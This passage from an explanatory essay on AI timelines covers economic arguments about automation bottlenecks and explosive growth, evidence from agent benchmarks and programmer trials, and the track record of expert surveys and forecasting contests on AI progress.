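where *f* is the share of working time that AI leaves unchanged and *s* is how many times faster the rest becomes. With *f* at one half and *s* at 100, output rises 1.98-fold. If 80% of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest is unchanged, output at most quintuples (1/0.2). Even that assumes everyone whose work disappeared can move into the remaining fifth. A programmer who can't retrain as a builder adds nothing to construction.

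Ramani and Wang gave several reasons to expect the remaining share to be large. Robots' motor skills lagged far behind language models' abilities, and housing, health care, manufacturing and transport all involve physical work. A lot of expert knowledge isn't written down, so a model can't learn it from text. For example, someone who has never cooked won't become a good cook by reading a detailed recipe. People also block technologies that already work. Drivers on the London Underground earned nearly twice the national median, although technology that could at least partly replace them had existed for decades.

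One objection is that AI could automate research and then find ways around these obstacles. Ramani and Wang answered that research has bottlenecks too. If AI summarizes papers instantly but a person still has to pipette fluids into test tubes, the next paper has to wait for the pipetting. This argument is stronger for biology than for AI research, which happens mostly on computers, though experiments there still take time and compute.

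Their economic argument has held up better than their technical one. They quoted an estimate that a further tenfold increase in training compute was "not practical", and they doubted that existing methods could go much further. Models have since improved a great deal, partly through methods that needed less compute than they expected. That progress reduces the share of tasks AI can't do, but it doesn't refute the claim that the remaining tasks will limit growth.

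### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined these objections using standard economic models. They defined explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak in a single year, and gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by such growth this century. Erdil, the most skeptical of the three forecasters in Habryka's dialogue, had long timelines but still thought AI's eventual effect could be huge.

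Their treatment of bottlenecks allows for some substitution. Cheap, abundant design work can partly make up for a shortage of builders, for instance if it produces houses that take fewer hours to put up. They assumed that AI supplies unlimited amounts of the automated work and found that

output multiple = f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

Here *ρ* is a negative number that measures how well one kind of work can substitute for another. A more negative *ρ* means a worse bottleneck.

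| Share of tasks left to people | No substitution | Partial substitution (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times the output | 4 times |
| 20% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |

The fivefold limit is therefore the most pessimistic case. A value of −1 is within the range of economists' estimates for the American economy, but those estimates concern capital and labor in general, and substitution between particular tasks could be harder. Erdil and Besiroglu also conceded that AI labor won't be unlimited. If AI adds at most nine times the existing input to each task, even full automation raises output at most tenfold.

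The speed of automation matters as much as its extent. Fivefold growth takes about six years at 30% a year and 54 years at 3%. If AI took over 80% of tasks within six years, growth could be explosive during that period even with no substitution. Spread over 30 years, the same change would mean growth of about 5.5% a year, which is very fast for a rich country but not explosive.

Their strongest argument applies when AI can replace people almost everywhere. An economy can add AI workers faster than human ones by spending its profits on more chips, and the AI workers then produce more profits to reinvest. If AI workers also make discoveries, doubling the machines and workers more than doubles output. Using 2023 hardware prices and a common estimate of the brain's computing speed, they calculated that the hardware for one AI worker might cost $15,000. At that price, growth could pass 30% if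 the economy saved a fifth of its income. With an estimate of the brain's speed ten times higher, explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices.

They thought regulation was unlikely to prevent such growth, because the rewards for allowing AI would be so large. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country, and smugglers defeated the ban. But the failure of an export ban is weak evidence about domestic rules, such as a requirement that a doctor sign off on every diagnosis. Such a rule could keep people doing part of the work for a long time.

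### A forecast made of ten steps

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders of OpenAI doubted that AI would get that far by 2043. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), they asked whether AI would do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less, which they took to mean under $25 an hour. They gave a 60% chance that developers would invent the necessary algorithms, 40% that AI would learn faster than people, 16% that it would be cheap enough to run, 60% that good robots would become cheap and plentiful, and 46% that chip and power production would grow enough. They then multiplied by the chances of avoiding derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemics and severe depressions:

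0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.4%

Critics objected that the steps are correlated. A world that has invented excellent algorithms will probably also have cheaper AI, better robots and investors eager to build chip factories, so multiplying the steps' separate probabilities gives too low an answer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had allowed for this by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded. Their 46% estimate for chips and power, for example, was much higher than it would have been without that assumption.

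That makes the method valid, but the answer still depends on how much each success raises the chance of the next. If the first step stays at 60% and each of the next four rises to 90%, the total is about 15% instead of 0.4%. It is hard to imagine a world with human-level algorithms clearly enough to say whether 46% or 90% is right for its chip factories, so the 0.4% is far too precise. The list is still a useful reminder that doing nearly all work requires robots, factories and power as well as a capable model.

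### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known recent case for slow change. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. A new model can appear in months, but firms then have to find uses for it, retrain people and reorganize their work. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners got most of the benefit only after they redesigned their buildings around it.

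Many people can also use a technology without using it much. In slides on the essay, Narayanan cites figures showing that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will go on resembling earlier technologies. The comparison with electricity is weakest for AI that can do a whole job. A factory owner had to rebuild around electric motors, whereas a firm could give an agent the same instructions it now gives a freelancer. If agents become that reliable, much of the reorganization that slowed earlier technologies may be unnecessary. How close they are is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tested it in several ways since 2025.

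### Experienced programmers

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Tasks took 19% longer with it, yet afterward they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. Their mistake is a good reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate their own gains. The trial is weaker evidence about programmers in general, because these programmers needed less help with code they knew so well.

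METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested a speedup instead. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown. The true gain was probably larger, because the estimates left out much of the work on which AI helped most. Some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

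### Freelance projects and research work

A test of whether AI can replace workers has to let it do the whole job. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

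This is the strongest evidence against the view that AI can only assist. The index covers many kinds of work that a program can't check automatically, and the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. However, freelance projects come with a clear brief and a definite end, and the index leaves out work that requires talking to the client along the way. A firm also saves less than the score suggests if it has to check every result to find the good 41%.

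Epoch AI's November test used tasks from its own research, and its staff graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The benchmarks therefore did not reflect a large difference in the quality of their work. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On other tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious problem for an agent that has to check its own work.

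The two results are compatible, because Epoch's standard was what it expects of its employees and the index's was a single finished project. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he called for much more work on measuring them. Neither test measures adoption, so even a score of 100% on the index would not refute his and Narayanan's prediction of slow economic change. Growth in output and in the hours of work that firms give to AI would test the prediction better.

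### How far real tasks lag behind benchmarks

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the estimated length of task they could complete with 80% success was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

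The OpenAI data support his view that real work is harder, but the size of the gap depends on the success rate he chose. His OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks. At that success rate the gap is roughly 15-fold, still large but far below 133-fold.

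An 80% success threshold is a harsh measure for real work, because some tasks may be impossible for anyone to complete with the information provided. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam lists this among the objections he has received, along with the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies whose data he used.

The gap may also come partly from whose time the researchers count. METR's human times are closer to a newcomer's, which can be many times as long as an expert's. If OpenAI counts the hours its own experts would need, this alone could explain much of a 33-fold difference.

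Naam also claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the pattern continues, it will undermine forecasts that treat a doubling of the benchmark horizon as a doubling of what AI can do at work.

Agents' performance also varies widely between kinds of work, which a single horizon doesn't show. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models. This fits the bottleneck argument, since people still have to do the parts that agents fail at. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI itself says that humans are "still central to AI development".

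## Surveys and forecasting contests, and how they fared

Many of the people who forecast when AI will match humans on nearly all cognitive tasks have also predicted benchmark scores and smaller milestones. The dates for enough of these predictions have passed to check their accuracy, but nobody can yet score the forecasts of human-level AI.

### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Professional forecasters predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks tested language models: MMLU, the 57-subject exam, and MATH, whose problems come from contests for strong high-school students. The best model at the time scored about 7% on MATH, while computer science students who tried 20 of the problems in an hour, without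 a calculator, scored between 40% and 90%.

The forecasters expected the best scores in June 2022 to be 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50% and 68%. The forecasters had thought anything above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express, which may explain some of the error on MMLU but doesn't explain the error on MATH. Steinhardt had separately hired Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, which worked without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would pass 50% even by 2026.

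Nearly all of the jump on MATH came from Minerva, the model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text. Google published the Minerva paper on 29 June 2022, a day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was still about 7%, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 post that Ajeya Cotra drafted with the journalist Kelsey Piper. If the contest had closed two days earlier, the forecast of 13% would have looked too optimistic. But the forecasters had not expected a score of about 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was too fast, so the timing explains only part of the error.

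Results on the other two benchmarks were less surprising. Models improved somewhat faster than expected at recognizing actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at classifying images altered to fool them.

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following June. He and his research group spent an hour listing ways scores might rise, such as larger models, more mathematical text and better methods of choosing among sampled solutions. He gave a 12% chance of no significant progress on MATH. His median forecasts were 73% for MATH and 82% for MMLU, and the results were 69.6% and 86.4%. Both results were close to the middle of his ranges, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. When he made these forecasts, Hypermind's forecasters expected only 72.5% on MMLU, although Steinhardt had worked out that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%.

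Two results are too few to show that Steinhardt is a reliable forecaster, but they suggest that someone who has underestimated progress once can correct for it, at least when forecasting a familiar benchmark a year ahead.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest in which 169 people spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, and the rest were experts on AI or on other risks to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what later happened in AI.

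| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on AI, but neither group expected progress this fast. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50, so these forecasters evidently weren't too cautious about technology in general.

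Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had come due. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, and such a rule works well for those.

Participants also forecast when an advanced AI would arrive. It had to answer questions in many fields, solve programming interview problems, learn an old video game and pass a two-hour test in which people try to expose it as a machine. Rose Hadshar and the Institute report a median forecast of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. Only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered.

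The tournament offers little support for trusting the experts' earlier date because they predicted the benchmarks better. The Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. It didn't report the same comparison for AI dates, but correctly predicting a test score two years ahead may be equally uninformative about those dates.

The superforecasters' date also depended heavily on the definition of AGI. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey question described cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or transform the world as profoundly, which was a harder target than the one they had expected by 2060. More superforecasters answered the survey question than the earlier one, and they no longer had an incentive to be accurate.

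### What the surveys of researchers asked

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about such dates three times. All respondents had recently published at leading conferences. In the table, *every task* and *every occupation* mean that machines do the work better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
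|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The first survey appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The second, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), closed about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the third, in 2023, took place seven months after the release of GPT-4. The third survey recruited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that those from the original two gave very similar answers to those from the other four. They also compared respondents with non-respondents and found no sign of a difference large enough to matter much.

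The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is a bigger problem. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In all three surveys it was more than 60 years later. AI Impacts told only the people asked about tasks to assume that science continues without major disruption, and had only the people asked about occupations think through particular jobs first, such as a surgeon's.

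A second change of wording had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the years in which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. Anyone with a settled view should give matching answers to both. For machines being able to do every task, the first group's answers implied even odds in 17 years and the second group's in 34. AI Impacts weighted the two equally, which produced the published date of 2047.

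Most respondents therefore probably had no particular date in mind and worked one out when asked, so 2047 is weak evidence that human-level AI will arrive in the 2040s. The result also depends on the statistical method, because analysts have to choose a curve to fit each person's answers and then a way of combining the curves (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* reports one analysis in which the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

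Changes between surveys are more informative, because the wording stayed almost the same. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. The date for every task had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Researchers clearly came to think that human-level AI was closer. But the dates for 32 narrower milestones moved by an average of only one year, and 11 of them moved later. Those dates would probably have moved more if the researchers had revised their views by thinking through particular tasks.

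### How the researchers' milestones turned out

In 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the first two surveys. The 2016 respondents did well. They had placed six milestones too early and six too late, and they correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023. But they tended to place language and programming milestones too late, and robotics and games milestones too early. They had expected AI to fold laundry by about 2021 and to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, and neither had happened by 2023.

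The 2022 survey looks much worse, with nine milestones reached early and none late. Three of the nine had already happened when AI Impacts asked about them, including an AI's victory over top poker players in 2019. ChatGPT reached five more within months, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

That score is lopsided partly because Alexander did the scoring in 2023. The earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet. A fairer test is to count the milestones that arrived before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance of arriving. If the forecasts were good, at most about three of the 32 should have arrived that early, but eight did. The researchers had underestimated progress, but less uniformly than a score of nine to nothing suggests.

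Alexander's explanation for why the same kind of expert did so much worse in 2022 is that people may choose a number of years that sounds long enough for a hard problem and give the same number whenever someone asks. For a milestone reached in 2023, an answer of "about six years" would have been off by one year in 2016 and by five in 2022. Charles Platt similarly observed that forecasts always seem to put human-level AI about 30 years away. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical milestone date moved back by three years. It would not have moved if experts had kept to the same date, and would have moved by six years if they had kept giving the same number of years.

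The 2023 respondents also underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. They expected it to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top journal and 27 years to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, but it did both within three years.

### Changes of mind around GPT-4

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and build a record of accuracy, has two popular questions about when AGI will arrive. The easier one requires a single system that can, among other things, solve a college-entrance mathematics test and play a difficult video game. The harder one adds expert knowledge, robotics and a two-hour test in which judges try to expose the machine. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported soon after GPT-4's release that, within about a year, the forecast for the easier question had moved from October 2042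 to January 2026, and the forecast for the harder one from mid-2057 to October 2031.

GPT-4 was responsible for only part of this. Hadshar reports that at the end of October 2022, before ChatGPT, the dates were 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one, so most of the movement had already happened. Alexander traces the drop on the easier question to around April 2022, when Google described its PaLM model. PaLM was mainly a larger model trained with more compute, and some forecasters took its results as confirmation that scaling still worked. The date on the harder question moved a further nine years after October, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 may well have contributed to that change.

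A reader of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* fitted a line to the falling forecasts for the harder question and calculated that the predicted date would match the current date in October 2025. The same method gave October 31, 2023 when applied only to forecasts made since the start of 2022. How fast people revise their forecasts is a poor guide to when the event will happen.

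Some famous researchers publicly shortened their forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 and told The New York Times that he no longer believed AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. Soon afterward he suggested 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, told a US Senate committee that summer that he and many others had not expected systems like ChatGPT to be such a big advance. He now thought human-level AI might be only years or decades away. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had expected it to take hundreds of years, said he was similarly shocked.

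These revisions are good evidence that the progress surprised people who knew the field well. They are weaker evidence about when human-level AI would arrive, because changes of mind are reported more often than unchanged views. LeCun saw the same models and still thought language models would not reach human-level ability.

### Should past surprises shorten forecasts?

In the Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra and Piper used this record to argue that "many experts will soon be surprised yet again". Forecasters who keep making errors in the same direction should adjust for them. The post also identified low estimates of training costs as a possible cause of the next error. Both groups in the 2022 tournament had predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million, while Cotra expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025. The experts had started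 with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion, so talking to other forecasters may have made their answers worse.

A mistaken assumption about spending is a better reason to revise a forecast than surprise alone, because the forecaster can work out how the mistake affected the forecast. Someone who had assumed spending of $150 million should expect more capable models after learning that companies plan to spend $1 billion. An unexpected score on the MATH benchmark is much harder to interpret.

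The same surveys contain surprises in the other direction, such as the delays in robotics and games. Cotra and Piper acknowledged these but focused on MATH and MMLU because they were writing about language models. That focus makes sense for predicting the next language model, but less so for predicting when machines will do every task better than people, since that date depends on the tasks machines master last. Steinhardt's group had also helped create both benchmarks and intended them to be hard for the models of the time, so scores started near the bottom, with a lot of room to rise surprisingly and almost none to fall.

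Someone who accepts the argument still has to decide how much to correct the forecasts. In 2021 forecasters thought a score of about 50% on MATH was four years away, and it took one. The 2022 survey estimated that machines able to do every task were 38 years away. Subtracting the same three years from that estimate gives 2057, while dividing it by the same factor of four gives about 2032. The MATH result gives no reason to prefer either method.

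Forecasters can also correct too much, or correct twice for the same surprise. Steinhardt's 2023 forecasts were slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU, so by then he had no clear bias to correct. Past surprises are therefore a good reason to widen a forecast and give more weight to early dates, but they aren't enough to determine a new median.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters predicted results on the next round of benchmarks more accurately. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. Many were early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

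| Measure | Around the start of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

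The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Unlike the contestants of 2021, this group already expected fast progress, so the result doesn't show that AI researchers in general had become better forecasters. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think those gains reveal little about real work.

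The respondents' largest error was underestimating AI revenue. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's August 2024 revenue. Combined revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, at the upper end of the growth many respondents assumed, gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents also overestimated public worry about AI, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

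Cotra came third of the 421, but her next forecasts still went wrong within weeks. In January 2026 she forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved at least once 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

She may have overcorrected. In November, METR used new tasks to estimate the best models at about a working week, near the top of her January range and well short of 100 hours. The task suite had changed in between and the estimates are rough, so the comparison doesn't show which forecast was better.

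Other forecasters have also changed direction more than once. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks individuals who have published dates for AGI. In 2023 and 2024 they mostly moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 mostly later. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Forecasters who could predict the direction of their next change should already have made it.

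### The 2026 panel

The most careful recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which collected answers in April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

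Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than the panel's overall forecast. If the chance of AGI this century is 80%, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The experts' conditional chance is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall median is about 2057.

In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents thought that machines able to do every task were 24 years away. In 2026, the Institute's experts also put AGI 24 years away, even though their definition left out physical work and AI models had improved greatly since 2023. This may be a coincidence, since different people were answering different questions, but it would also fit with people choosing a number of years that sounds reasonable. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, who use explicit forecasting models, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

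The panel's short-term forecasts already looked too low before the survey closed. Its median expert expected the best model's 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is a reason to doubt the panel's sense of the current pace on software tasks, but it is much weaker evidence against a date that depends on every office job, including those whose results no program can check.
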